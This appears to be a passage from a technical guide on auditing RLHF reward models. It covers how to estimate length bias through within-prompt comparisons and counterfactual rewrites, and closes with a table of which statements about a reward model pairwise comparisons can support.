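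Published measures of length bias differ in whether they compare responses to the same prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots the average score of preferred responses against their length, which mostly compares different prompts. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* standardises score and length within each prompt before fitting a line, which removes the offsets between prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) predicts which of two candidates wins from their difference in length. On its utilitarianism test, every model favoured the longer candidate, but accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the original accuracy, so length explained little of the models' success.

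The within-prompt slope of 0.50 is still only an association, because the longer responses may also contain more useful facts. The auditor therefore applies RATE to the three longer responses. GPT-4o shortens each by 100 words without removing facts, then lengthens the result by 100 words without adding facts. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| Version | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
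| Original long response | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Shortened | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Lengthened again | 1.7 | 4.7 |

Comparing the originals with the shortened versions suggests that 100 extra words lower the reward by 0.1, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that they raise it by 0.1. The second estimate is better if RATE's assumptions hold. Most of the original 0.50 therefore came from other qualities of the longer responses.

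A real audit needs many more prompts. Nadaf's library includes a length test with just three pairs, and Nadaf rightly treats its results as only a rough indication.

To judge whether an increase of 0.1 per 100 extra words is large, the auditor can compare it with the effect of another edit to the response, scored by the same model. If inserting a factual error lowers the reward by 1.0, then 1,000 extra words would offset the error, provided that the effect of length stays constant. The ratio between the two effects does not depend on the scale of the model's rewards.

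The model may have learned this preference from people. To find out, the auditor can ask annotators to compare the shortened and lengthened versions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means 52.5% of people prefer the longer version, and it would take about 3,100 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence. If people are indifferent, the preference for length is an error in the reward model.

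### Statements an auditor might make

Every statement in the table could be true of a particular network. The second column shows whether ordinary comparisons, which are between responses to the same prompt, support the statement as a claim about people's preferences.

| Statement | Do comparisons support it? | Assumption or further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "This response scores 4." | No | Ratings or anchor labels that fix the level |
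| "This prompt is scored low." | No | Ratings, anchor labels or comparisons across prompts |
| "This response is better than that one." (same prompt) | Yes | Enough comparisons to link them, and choices that one set of scores can fit |
| "This edit raises the score." | Yes | Comparisons that cover edits of this kind |
| "This edit adds 0.5." | Yes, conditionally | The same coverage, plus logistic noise with a fixed scale |
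| "This model has stronger preferences than that one." | Not from raw gaps | A common unit, such as the effect of the same edit in both models |
| "The model rewards length." | Yes, from comparisons within prompts | Rewrites that change only length, or errors that cancel |
| "This word in the prompt raises the score." | No | Comparisons across prompts; its effect on the gap between two responses needs only ordinary ones |
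| "This word matters most." (from replacing words in the response) | Yes, for the replacements tested | Coverage of the edited responses; their order is enough to find the largest drop |
| "This word matters most." (from a gradient) | Not by themselves | A network that behaves smoothly between token embeddings |
| "These two models learned the same reward." | Yes, for the responses sampled | Near-zero distance after centring and rescaling, on a sample that includes what trained policies write |
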